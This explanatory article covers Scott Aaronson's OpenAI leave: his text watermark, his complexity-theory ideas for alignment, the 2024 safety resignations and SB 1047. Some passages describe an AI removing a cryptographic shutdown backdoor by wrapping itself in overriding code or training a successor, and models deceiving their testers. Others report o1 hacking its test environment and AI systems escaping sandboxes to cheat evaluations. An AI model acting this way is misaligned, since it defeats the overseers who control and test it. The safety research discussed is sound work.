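# Scott Aaronson's Two Years at OpenAI: His Departure, the 2024 Safety Resignations and the Unreleased Text Watermark

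## Why did a complexity theorist go to OpenAI, and what did he do there?

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was on leave at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from June 2022 to the summer of 2024. He went there to work on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. His main project was a text watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a language model's output that someone with the right key can test for. OpenAI did not release it while he was there. The two people who had recruited him resigned a few months before his leave ended.

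His own field is some distance from this work. Most of his research is in computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires as it gets bigger, and in quantum computing. In The Texas Orator's *An Interview with Dr. Scott Aaronson*, he describes a quantum computer as a device for choreographing interference so that the contributions to each wrong answer cancel out and the contributions to the right one add up. He has degrees from Cornell and Berkeley, directs the quantum information center he founded in Austin, and has won the ACM Prize in Computing, according to Stony Brook University's talk notice *Theoretical Computer Science and AI Alignment*.

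### Recruitment and terms

In mid-2022 OpenAI had a language model, GPT-3, and an image generator, DALL-E 2. ChatGPT came out half a year later. The company had investors and paying customers, and a nonprofit controlled it. The nonprofit's stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

The job offer came through Aaronson's blog, Shtetl-Optimized, where readers had asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He replied that he would need a technical question, even a small one, that he might be able to answer and on which he had an unusual angle. Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's safety group, saw the exchange, wrote to ask if he was serious, and then put him in touch with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Aaronson later told Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he had expected the logistics to rule it out, since he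 had two young children, a wife who was also a professor in Austin, and a group of students and postdocs. OpenAI told him that he could work remotely, visit every month or two and keep running his quantum group, and that it would pay his salary so he wouldn't have to teach.

In his June 2022 blog post *OpenAI!*, Aaronson announced a one-year leave. He would work mostly from home in Texas and keep 30% of his time for the quantum center and his students. He had signed a nondisclosure agreement but promised to keep blogging his general thoughts about safety. He was to study what, if anything, computational complexity can contribute to a principled understanding of alignment, and he wrote that he did not know the answer.

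Early in 2023, Aaronson told Filan that he did not know whether he would stay beyond the year, but was open to anything that let him remain in Austin and continue his quantum research. That November, he told the Texas Orator that he was in his second year. In between, OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work on aligning AI more capable than people. Aaronson already reported to both, which is presumably how he joined the team. In his May 2024 post *Openness on OpenAI*, he counts himself a member and calls them his "bosses". He was a temporary contractor throughout, with no equity.

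In the first days, some people on social media wondered whether OpenAI just wanted to be able to say that Scott Aaronson was working on safety. He replied in an update to the announcement that he could not prove they shouldn't worry, and that people would have to judge him by his work. But he wrote that the people he had met engaged with the questions in detail and seemed to mean what they said. His answer was honest but offered limited evidence, because it was a new recruit's impression of the people who had recruited him. It also left open what the company would do once safety work required it to give something up.

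### "Reform" alignment

Since about 2006, Aaronson had known the people who worry about superintelligent AI, above all Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely identified with the idea that such an AI would probably destroy humanity. He kept his distance because he couldn't see how anyone would make progress on the problem, though he did think superhuman AI was possible. He told Filan that he saw no reason for the human brain to be the limit of what physics allows. In his view, a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data, so that something other than the researcher's own judgment can reveal mistakes. Quantum computing relied for decades on theory with hardly any experiments, while deep learning relied on experiments with hardly any theory. Alignment had neither until GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, which people could already misuse and on which researchers could test remedies.

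In November 2022, in *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson gave this position a name borrowed from Judaism. The "Orthodox" camp was Yudkowsky and his institute, MIRI. The "Reform" camp was Aaronson and, he thought, a large share of the safety researchers then in universities and companies. Both camps expect AI to transform civilization and think it could go catastrophically wrong. The Orthodox mostly fear an AI that deceives everyone and then strikes within hours or days. Reform people worry at least as much about bad humans with powerful AI, and about a slow disaster that well-informed people see coming for decades but nobody has the incentive to stop. They want the support of the public and mainstream science. They also doubt that an AI could get very far on intelligence alone, without a power supply, a way of acting on the physical world and probably some human allies.

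Aaronson's disagreement with the Orthodox about existing systems mattered most for his job. The Orthodox consider the dangers of models like GPT-3 trivial compared with those of future systems, while Aaronson saw work on such models as one of the only ways to find out which safety ideas are any good.

This only works if dangerous abilities emerge gradually, and he thinks they will. His example for Filan was a request to GPT for a sorting program that mistreats the number five without a reader of the code noticing. GPT produced code with a condition called "not five". He said this put its ability to deceive at about preschool level, and that one could expect to see an AI at elementary school level before one that takes over the world. He agreed with Yudkowsky that the problem sounded hopeless if an AI could jump from harmless to plotting in a single step.

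Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, replied at length in the comments. He thought half of the eight contrasts caricatured the Orthodox side, and pointed out that even Yudkowsky had often talked about a takeoff of something like six months. He accepted the contrast about existing systems but used it to support the Orthodox view. The Orthodox are so gloomy, he wrote, because feedback from reality is hard to get and humans have a terrible record of solving problems without it. He also questioned how studying DALL-E's failures would show which methods will still work on an AI that may be deceiving its testers.

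The post doesn't answer this question. Aaronson partly answered it in December 2025 in *Theory and AI Alignment*, the write-up of a talk, where he described the worry that methods supported only by experiments will stop working when it counts. Any model that a reputable company releases will have told its testers that it loves humans. Tests alone don't distinguish a model that will keep acting that way from one that is waiting to act differently. To tell them apart, one would want theorems about how a model behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on, and there are hardly any.

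### What complexity theory had to offer

OpenAI hired him with a particular kind of theorem in mind. The best known is IP = PSPACE, from 1990. It concerns a verifier with little computing power who questions a prover with unlimited power who can't be trusted. By choosing the questions cleverly, the verifier can find the correct answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. For example, an alien that had solved chess could convince us in a short conversation that White has a forced win, even if we didn't trust it. With a human as the verifier and a powerful AI as the prover, this would be a way to supervise something much smarter than ourselves.

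Aaronson never developed this beyond an analogy. The theorem's proof writes the disputed claim as a circuit of logic gates, then reinterprets the gates as polynomials over a large finite field, where a few random checks can expose a false claim. This works for "White has a forced win" because that claim has an exact definition. There is no such definition for "This AI will be nice", and finding one may be most of the problem. Aaronson told Filan that in their weekly calls Sutskever would congratulate him on the watermark and then ask for the complexity-theoretic definition of goodness, on which Aaronson had little progress to report.

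Aaronson also had early hopes for interpretability, the effort to work out what a neural network is doing from its internals. He found that nearly all the progress there came from trying things out, and he had no advantage over hundreds of OpenAI engineers in doing that. Cryptography in or around a model suited him better.

One such idea, besides the watermark, was a hidden off switch. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues had shown how to plant a backdoor in certain simple networks, so that a secret input triggers strange behavior and finding the backdoor requires solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. They saw this as a threat, but Aaronson realized that the secret input could also be a shutdown command that the AI could not find in its own weights. However, an AI could get rid of a backdoor without finding it. It could wrap itself in code that overwrites any shutdown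 output, or train a successor that lacks the switch, though it would then have to ensure that the successor shared its goals. Aaronson still lists a proper definition of an "unremovable" backdoor as an open problem.

### Coincidences in circuits

In a May 2024 comment on his blog, Aaronson mentioned a talk called "Circuit Conspiracies" that he had just given at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. He wrote that it included a class of open problems that comes up in both interpretability and near-term quantum experiments. He has co-written papers on a question of this kind in each field.

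The interpretability version comes from Paul Christiano, once Aaronson's student at MIT, who helped start OpenAI's safety group and then left to found the Alignment Research Center. The center's paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* begins with a remark by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, we would expect that somebody could explain why.

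To make this exact, take a reversible circuit, one that scrambles strings of $3n$ bits so that no two inputs give the same output. Ask whether any input that ends in $n$ zeros comes out ending in $n$ zeros too. There are $2^{2n}$ such inputs, and in a random circuit each has a chance of about $2^{-n}$, so the chance that none of them does it is roughly

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 10$, one expects about a thousand hits, and the chance of getting none is around 1 in $10^{445}$. Yet some circuits have none, such as a circuit that flips every bit, where the reason is obvious. The conjecture is that there is always a reason of some kind. More exactly, it is that there is a fast checking procedure that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice. For every circuit with no hits, some advice makes the procedure accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

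A trained neural network is also very unlikely, since it does far better on its data than a random one. If the conjecture holds, that is evidence that unlikely behavior leaves a structure people can find. If it fails, inscrutable circuits may be common, and some may be inside AI models. Aaronson is skeptical of the conjecture. He suspects that a network with the rare property will usually have it for some totally obscure reason.

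Christiano's group used reversible circuits because random neural networks are awkward. Many of them compute nearly the same output whatever the input, and then "no input ever gives the bad output" is no coincidence at all. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out which networks avoid this. It depends on the activation function $\sigma$, the simple nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input. Feed two unrelated inputs into a very wide random layer, and the correlation between the results is

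$$\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]},$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. That is zero only when $\sigma$ averages to zero. For ReLU, a very common choice that replaces negative numbers with zero, it is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, after a single layer, and it creeps towards 1 as the layers pile up. Subtract $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ from ReLU and the problem goes away. So the question now makes sense for neural networks, provided they are enormously wider than they are deep and have had no training. Nobody has answered it there, and Dunbar and Aaronson do not claim to.

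On the quantum side, the standard way to show that a quantum computer beats ordinary ones is to have it sample from the outputs of a random circuit. Checking the samples takes an ordinary computer exponential time, which limits such experiments to about 60 qubits. Aaronson and Zhang (2024), in *On verifiable quantum advantage with peaked circuit sampling*, propose "peaked" circuits, which look random but produce one particular string much more often than a random circuit would, so anyone who knows the string can check the answer quickly. Can an ordinary computer distinguish random circuits that happen to be peaked from other random circuits? Perhaps most are peaked for a simple reason, such as a long run of gates followed by gates that undo them, or perhaps most have no such structure and favor one string by chance.

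Aaronson and Zhang leave that open. They did find that peaks are easier to make than one might think. With 12 qubits and 40 layers of random gates, adding ten layers tuned to create a peak gave one string a probability of about 0.2, compared with 0.0002 if all strings were equally likely. However, the peak shrinks exponentially as qubits are added.

Interpretability researchers need to be able to find the reason behind an unlikely circuit, but the quantum experiment is only worth running if no one can find it.

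Aaronson has never made large claims for this work. After seven or eight months at OpenAI, he told Filan that he could spend five or ten years on watermarking alone and still not fully solve it. In 2025, after his leave had ended, he wrote that he had no systematic answer to how theorists can help with alignment, only a collection of problems where theory had helped or plausibly could.

### How a language model writes

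The watermark relies on the randomness in how language models produce text. A model generates text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "The ball rolls down the", nearly all the probability goes to "hill", but elsewhere several tokens may be about equally likely. The software around the model then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature adjusts this draw. At one, the software follows the model's probabilities exactly, and at zero it always picks the most likely token. Aaronson's scheme keeps the probabilities the same and changes only the source of the randomness.

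## Why did he leave, and what did he say about the others who left?

Aaronson left OpenAI because his contract ran out. In November 2023, six months before Sutskever and Leike resigned, he told his readers that it would end the following summer. Their resignations therefore can't be the reason he left, and he never presented his exit as a protest. In May 2024 he mostly defended OpenAI, but by the autumn he was publicly opposing it on one issue and regretting its direction on another.

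### The board crisis and the resignations

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing. The board gave Altman no warning and refused to explain itself, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI fires and then rehires Sam Altman*. Almost every employee threatened to quit, and Altman was back within a week. A few senior leaders had complained to the board about him that fall, according to press reports gathered in *OpenAI facts from a weekend*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

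In *Updates!*, a blog post written during the crisis, Aaronson said he knew only what was in the press, even though he talked to Sutskever nearly every week. When a reader asked whether he had signed the staff petition for the board to resign, he said he hadn't, because he was a contractor with an academic career to go back to and didn't think it was his place. He thought the board had made a terrible mess of the messaging and execution, but he wanted to know what had prompted the decision before he took a firmer view.

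On May 14, 2024, Sutskever announced that he was leaving and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was safe and beneficial. Leike resigned within a day and criticized the company in posts on X on May 17. He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune that day, covered the posts and Bloomberg's report that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into other research.

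Leike's most concrete complaint was that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. He wrote that its research was getting harder and harder to do. When OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, it publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. According to a running LessWrong summary, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, someone on the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI often denied the team's requests.

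Other safety researchers had already left or soon followed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued with Aaronson about "Reform" alignment, quit in April 2024 after losing trust in the leadership's ability to handle human-level AI responsibly. That August he told Fortune that, by his estimate, about 30 people had been working on the long-term safety of such AI and about 16 remained (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up". Those who left included John Schulman, the cofounder who had apparently taken over the Superalignment work when Leike left.

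The count comes from one former employee, who gave it four months after he left and said he couldn't speak to everyone's reasons. He also said some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI told Fortune it was proud of its safety record and gave no figure of its own.

### The exit agreements

Few of the people who left explained why in public. One likely reason is the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen it, reported in May 2024 that it forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned.

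Altman replied on May 18 that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He wrote that the clause should never have been in the documents, that he hadn't known about it, and that it embarrassed him. But a threat can keep people quiet even if no one carries it out, as the LessWrong summary pointed out, and Kokotajlo had given up his equity. Later that month OpenAI released former employees from their promises not to criticize the company, except where it had made the same promise to them.

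None of this applied to Aaronson, who had no equity to lose. When the first commenter on his May post asked whether he was free to criticize OpenAI, he replied that as far as he knew he was. In September he added that nobody had ever asked him to sign a nondisparagement agreement, and that OpenAI had no power over him as long as he kept its confidential information to himself. So no contract required him to speak well of the company in May, though he still worked there.

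### "Openness on OpenAI"

That post appeared about a week after the resignations. Aaronson wrote that he was sad that both men had left, as he had come to admire them tremendously, and that Leike's exit had shocked him. He planned to spend his last months at OpenAI on safety work, such as helping to get the watermark deployed. He intended to remain an academic afterwards, because he never wanted a job that required him to speak for an organization or censor himself about the problems he was working on.

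The commenters mostly argued about a different passage, in which he wrote that in two years of visiting the office and meeting leaders and engineers, he had never found a "smoke-filled room" where insiders laughed at the people who take safety seriously. He described everyone he met as smart, earnest and serious about getting AI right. He admitted that he had mostly dealt with safety-minded staff, and that outsiders could fairly ask whether good intentions survive bad incentives. He also didn't know how much computing power should go to alignment, what governments should make AI companies do, or what employees should be free to say.

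John Schilling, a commenter, wrote that nobody would have let Aaronson into such a room without a contract forbidding him to mention it. Seth Finkelstein compared Aaronson to someone who can't understand how Trump won because they've never met anyone who admitted to voting for him. Aaronson replied that he had only reported what he saw and hadn't said that the room couldn't exist. But he thought the simplest explanation was that nearly everyone at OpenAI believed in building AI that benefits humanity, though to different extents and with wildly different ideas of what that meant in practice. Michael Vassar thought the part about wildly different ideas sounded like a description of bad faith.

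Aaronson's stronger evidence came from the people who had left. He knew most of them and had talked to many afterwards, and he said their view of the leadership's motives was closer to his than to Schilling's. Their view carries some weight because they had more reason than he did to think badly of OpenAI. But some of them may have signed the agreement, so it's hard to know how freely they talked.

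A commenter called hnau wrote that technology companies often have a team that exists mainly to placate senior researchers, which engineers call a "science project". If Superalignment was such a team, managers would have given it computing power last, even if nobody ridiculed it in private. That is close to what Leike described. Aaronson didn't reply to this comment.

Aaronson was in a poor position to check Leike's claim. Leike ran the team and had to find the computing power for its experiments, while Aaronson worked mostly from Texas on theory that needed little of it. He told another commenter that watermarking had never been a great fit for Superalignment, and that most of the people who mattered for deploying it were on other teams. He could judge whether the people he talked to were sincere, and he may well have been right about them. But sincere people can still leave a team short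 of computing power, and nothing he wrote contradicts Leike on that.

Aaronson conceded more to OpenAI's critics about incentives. He found them most persuasive when they granted that the vast majority of employees had excellent intentions and then argued that this might not be enough. A commenter called MaxM argued roughly this, saying that OpenAI offered people pay packages that might make them very rich, but also expected them to risk it all if the company fell short of its ethical goals. MaxM thought the personalities of the leaders hardly mattered under rules like that.

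Aaronson suggested two standards for judging OpenAI. People who take AI catastrophe seriously can reasonably hold it to "ridiculously, world-historically high standards" and criticize it for falling short. Everyone else should judge it like any other company, and he thought it came off really well by that measure, since other companies had knowingly sold leaded gasoline, asbestos and cigarettes. Kokotajlo wanted the high standard to apply more widely. He wrote that anyone who expects AI as capable as people should use it, whether or not they believe in a particular disaster, just as nobody lets SpaceX build nuclear missiles. Aaronson didn't say which standard he used. But in the same post he called his 15 years of mostly avoiding the subject of AI catastrophe a huge mistake, so by his own rule he should use the high one.

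The board crisis also convinced him that safety people having "bad vibes" would never be enough to slow AI development, and that it would take dramatic evidence, from real life or from a controlled experiment. He therefore came to value research on dangerous capabilities more relative to other safety work, because it can produce a warning before anyone gets hurt.

A few weeks later, Aaronson recommended *Situational Awareness*, an essay by another former colleague, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had been on the Superalignment team and had left OpenAI in disputed circumstances. *Situational Awareness* predicts that AI will transform civilization within five to ten years. It urges the United States to reach superintelligence before China does, starting by making sure nobody can steal its best models. In a blog post of the same title, Aaronson called the essay one of the most extraordinary documents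 he had ever read.

He was more reserved in the comments. One reader objected that a race with China makes no sense while nobody knows how to align a superintelligent AI, and Aaronson agreed that Aschenbrenner had only weak answers to this. He also wrote that nobody knows whether the cost of more intelligence will eventually start rising exponentially. His own reason to care about the scenario was that AI that helps bad people destroy the world might arrive decades before AI that decides to do it by itself.

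### Against OpenAI on SB 1047

Aaronson was back at UT Austin by September 2024. In his blog post *In Support of SB 1047*, he thanked OpenAI for the chance to witness history and contribute here and there, and said he wished he had done more. He promised to blog his reflections on AI safety over the next few months, starting with the bill, on which he and the company disagreed.

SB 1047 was a California bill to regulate the largest AI models. The legislature had passed it by wide margins, and it was waiting for Governor Gavin Newsom's signature. Aaronson thought it did remarkably little. A company that spent more than $100 million on training a model would have to notify the government and submit a safety plan. Employees who raised safety concerns would get legal protection. A company that failed to take reasonable precautions would be liable if its AI then caused a catastrophe, which he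 presumed was true already.

OpenAI said it opposed the bill because regulation should come from the federal government. Aaronson replied that everyone agreed about that, but Congress was not going to act any time soon, and nearly every AI company was based in California or did business there. He argued that anyone serious about a problem can't turn down a real improvement in favor of an ideal one that isn't available. He suspected that many opponents cared little about the bill's contents and feared that any law would open the way to much harsher ones. That would be an argument against every possible AI regulation. He said that people who thought AI couldn't do serious harm had the least reason to object, since liability only matters if there is harm.

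He thought people could support the bill without sharing Yudkowsky's fears. He thought such a law would do almost nothing to stop a superintelligent AI that took over all at once. It would be most useful if the dangers grew slowly enough for governments to respond, as he expected.

The best objection concerned models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, are public, so that anyone can download and change them. Nick Moran, a commenter, pointed out that the bill made the original developer plan for modified versions too, including those that other people retrained for less than $10 million or combined with other software, however much that cost. Moran couldn't see how a developer could test for all that, even in principle, and concluded that the bill in effect banned publishing the weights of the largest models.

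Aaronson answered that without this clause the bill would be worthless, because it's trivial to strip out a model's safety training once you have the weights. Suppose a company finds that its model can help anyone start a pandemic, trains it to refuse, and publishes the weights. Someone else removes the refusals in a day, and a third person uses the model to kill ten million people. Aaronson thought the company would be guilty of something like reckless endangerment, and that the bill was meant to prevent such releases.

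Moran then changed the example so that the developer leaves all virology out of the training data, and the model has no dangerous knowledge to hide. An attacker supplies that knowledge from private documents and a second model, and uses the public model only for its general reasoning. Moran asked whether the developer would still be responsible, and Aaronson didn't answer. Aaronson's pandemic example works because the company already knows that its model is dangerous, whereas Moran's developer has no such knowledge. A court might well decide that Moran's developer had taken reasonable precautions, but the developer couldn't be sure of that before publishing, and a cautious company might keep its weights private for that reason alone.

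On this bill, Aaronson agreed with the people who had left in protest. Goldman reported that Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, had written to the bill's sponsor that OpenAI's complaints did not seem to be in good faith. Aaronson was a little gentler, remarking that the opponents all "coincidentally" had strong financial reasons to want no regulation. When Kokotajlo thanked him in the comments, Aaronson replied that Kokotajlo had shown great moral courage in refusing the nondisparagement agreement.

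### The veto and the restructuring

Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September, saying that it didn't go far enough because it didn't address the misuse of smaller models. Aaronson called this explanation disingenuous in *Sad times for AI safety*. A commenter replied that Newsom had also asked for regulation based on empirical evidence in his veto message, which is a more serious reason and one that Aaronson's post leaves out.

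In the same post, Aaronson discussed the news that OpenAI planned to become a fully for-profit company, no longer controlled by its nonprofit. He wrote that it now looked to many people as if the old board had been completely right to fear that Altman would move OpenAI away from its founding mission. He thought it was a shame that the board hadn't explained this clearly at the time. He added that he had "kinda liked the previous mission", as well as the beliefs Altman used to profess. In November 2023 he had withheld judgment because he didn't know the board's reasons. He still had no inside account of them, but the company's plans had made one of them, the fear about its mission, easier to believe.

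OpenAI revised that plan in May 2025, announcing that the nonprofit would keep control. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has to weigh a stated public mission alongside its shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and received a stake of about 26%. On paper, the board's worst fear did not come true, but OpenAI also dropped its earlier cap on investors' profits.

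### Back in Austin

*Theory and AI Alignment* came more than a year after Aaronson had promised to blog his reflections "over the next few months".

In October 2024, Aaronson was asking his readers whether anyone would pay for a single postdoc. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, then recommended a grant of $1,650,000 over three years to UT Austin for his research, according to its partner foundation, Good Ventures. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Aaronson said he would use it to build a group of students and postdocs to work on some of his OpenAI topics, including interpretability, cryptographic backdoors and how models behave on unfamiliar inputs. He also wanted the group to be a kind of consulting shop, where anyone in alignment could bring a problem in theoretical computer science. He started with two PhD students. In his foreword to *ChatGPT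 and the Meaning of Life*, a guest post by the UT Austin philosopher Harvey Lederman, Aaronson says they are both also part of the university's AI and Human Objectives Initiative, which Open Philanthropy supports too.

Aaronson stayed on speaking terms with OpenAI. He wrote in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, a post from August 7, 2026, that he was leaving in two days for a workshop at OpenAI on the end of mathematical research in the style he had known. This was probably the meeting of about 40 mathematicians described in The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026), though the article doesn't mention him. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the organizers, had just won one of the highest prizes in mathematics and announced at the ceremony that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety.

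A month later Aaronson criticized the company again, mildly. An OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after the company heard that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were making progress on it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that some might call this "unsportsmanlike". He found it implausible that OpenAI's models had gained much from training on the two mathematicians' chat logs, but he wanted to know what the company had known about their work, and when.

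By then, the kind of evidence he had said would be needed to slow AI down had also begun to appear. In an October 2024 comment, he noted that OpenAI's o1 model had passed a test by hacking the environment it was running in. He wrote that even skeptics had once agreed this would be a fire alarm, yet hardly anyone had noticed. In the August 2026 post, he reported that several AI systems had broken out of their test environments and hacked into servers to steal data, so far only to cheat on evaluations. He hoped the world would take this more seriously than the earlier warnings. In September he wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he himself had been wrong.

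## How does his watermark work, and how far can it be trusted?

Aaronson devised the scheme in autumn 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype. Aaronson outlined it that November in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, gave Filan the exact rule on AXRP in early 2023, and presented it at a Simons Institute workshop that August, as he noted in *Palate cleanser*. He never published a paper about it. In a 2026 blog post, *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, he says that by the time he sat down to write one, the field seemed to have absorbed the scheme and moved beyond it.

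Aaronson wanted a way to prove that a text came from GPT, because most of the misuses he could think of, from plagiarism to mass propaganda, required someone to hide GPT's involvement. OpenAI could have kept a database of everything GPT wrote, but anyone able to check whether a passage was in it might have learned what other people were using GPT for. It could also have trained a second AI to recognize GPT's style, but language models are meant to predict what a person would write, so the better GPT gets, the less its style differs from a person's.

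### Choosing a token

In place of the usual random draw, Aaronson's scheme uses a pseudorandom function. The outputs of such a function look random to anyone without its key, but anyone with the key can compute them again. For each candidate token $i$, the software feeds the function the last four tokens of the text plus the candidate, and gets back a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for that token, the software picks the token with the largest value of

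$$r_i^{1/p_i}.$$

Here is an example with three candidates:

| Token | $p_i$ | $r_i$ | $r_i^{1/p_i}$ | $-\ln(r_i)/p_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.315 | 1.16 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.475 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 9.16 |

B wins, although A was twice as likely, because B happened to get a high number. C would have needed a number above 0.93.

This rule chooses each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) gives the proof. The token with the largest $r_i^{1/p_i}$ is also the one with the smallest $-\ln(r_i)/p_i$, shown in the last column of the table. If $r_i$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then $-\ln(r_i)/p_i$ has an exponential distribution with rate $p_i$, the same distribution as the wait for an alarm that goes off at random,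 $p_i$ times a minute on average. The software in effect sets one alarm per token and picks the token whose alarm rings first. The probability that alarm $i$ rings first equals its share of the total rate, which is $p_i$ because the rates add up to 1.

Someone without the key therefore sees A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, as before. They would have to break the pseudorandom function to notice a difference in a single draw.

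### Finding the mark

The detector needs only the text and the key. It recomputes the number $r_t$ that belongs to each token in the text and adds up

$$S=\sum_t \ln\frac{1}{1-r_t}.$$

The detector doesn't need the prompt or the model's probabilities, which a teacher with a suspicious essay wouldn't have. Aaronson told a commenter that doing without them was in some sense the main technical problem his scheme solved.

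In ordinary text, the choice of words is unrelated to the numbers, and each token adds 1 to the total on average. The average is higher in watermarked text because tokens with high numbers were more likely to be chosen. Fernandez and colleagues show that a watermarked token of probability $p$ adds the harmonic number $H_{1/p}$ on average, which is $1+\tfrac12=1.5$ for a probability of 1/2 and about 2.08 for a probability of 1/4.

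If a text has 100 tokens, each chosen from two equally likely candidates, the total will be about 150 with the watermark and about 100 without it, with a standard deviation of 10. A gap of five standard deviations is unlikely to arise by chance.

For a token of probability 1, however, the formula gives $H_1=1$, the same as for ordinary text, because the software picks that token whatever its number is. Such tokens add noise but no evidence of the watermark, and the detector can't skip them because it can't identify them without the probabilities. A gap of five standard deviations takes 400 tokens if only half of them are coin flips, and 10,000 if one in ten is.

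The general rule depends on entropy, a measure of how much real choice the model has at each token. Aaronson told Filan that the number of tokens needed grows like

$$\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{\alpha},$$

where $\delta$ is the average entropy per token and $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of a wrong verdict. Confidence is cheap by this formula: going from one error in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the length. Low entropy is expensive. The result rests on a lower bound for the average score of watermarked text, which Aaronson stated in a talk without a proof. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) supplies one.

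With Kirchner's prototype, a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. So the scheme can work on an essay, but not on a one-line answer or a list of the first 200 primes, which is long but predictable. When a commenter joked in 2026 that a watermarked model would write "2+2=5", Aaronson pointed out that there is almost no entropy after the equals sign, so the watermark has almost nothing to act on.

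Code is harder to judge. Aaronson thinks most of it has plenty of entropy, since a programmer can choose variable names and spacing, and can write either `c=a+b` or `c=b+a`. A commenter called VZ objected that many projects use formatters that standardize the spacing, and that language models copy the conventions of the code around them, which leaves mainly names and comments to vary. VZ asked for experiments, and until someone reports some, I'd be wary of either answer.

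### False alarms

The worst mistake such a detector can make is to flag unmarked text, because the writer may then be wrongly accused of using AI. Fernandez and colleagues tested how often this happens by running 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens through the detectors with ten different keys. They found far more of these false positives than the theory of the time predicted.

Part of the trouble was that the usual test assumes the totals follow a bell curve. In the example above, that assumption gives ordinary text about a 3 in 10 million chance of reaching 150, while the exact distribution gives about 60 in 10 million, twenty times as high.

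The other cause was repetition. The same run of tokens always gets the same number, so in a repetitive text, one number that happens to be high can be counted many times. The researchers show an unmarked passage about a genus of insects, padded with a long string of line breaks. A rival scheme's detector calculated the odds of a chance result for this passage as 1 in $10^{21}$. The researchers fixed both problems by using the exact distribution and scoring each distinct run of tokens only once. After that, the false positives matched the theory, as long as the numbers depended on at least one earlier token.

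The watermark has a big advantage over tools that judge style. Its numbers come from a secret key, so the risk of wrongly flagging human writing as AI text is equally small for everyone, including people who write stiffly or in a second language.

Misses are much more common than false positives. With the threshold set to allow one false positive in 100,000, Fernandez and colleagues could not get Aaronson's scheme to detect more than about 80% of the answers from a small 2023 chatbot. A high score is therefore strong evidence that a text came from the model, but a low score doesn't rule that out.

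All this assumes that the key stays secret. If OpenAI published it, anyone could check a text, but anyone could also produce vile text with OpenAI's mark on it, as Filan pointed out. With a secret key, outsiders have to trust the company to report the result truthfully. Aaronson wanted a scheme with a public key for checking and a private one for marking, but in 2023 he didn't know how to build it. Cryptographers have since proposed some, according to *Watermarking for Generative Models* (Mantri and Wang, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes.

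### Does it make the writing worse?

In 2026, when Anthropic announced a related watermark for its Claude models, the technology blogger John Gruber objected that only his own needs should influence text generated for him. In a follow-up, which a reader quoted on Aaronson's blog, Gruber acknowledged the argument that the watermark changes only the source of the randomness. He still thought it highly unlikely that anyone could hide a detectable signal in word choice without affecting the meaning, and he wanted to see examples.

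Aaronson replied, rather rudely, that Gruber didn't understand how language models sample. Before sampling, there was only "a cloud of probabilities", with an enormous number of possible answers, all about equally good. The user was always going to get one of them at random, so there was no original document for the watermark to spoil.

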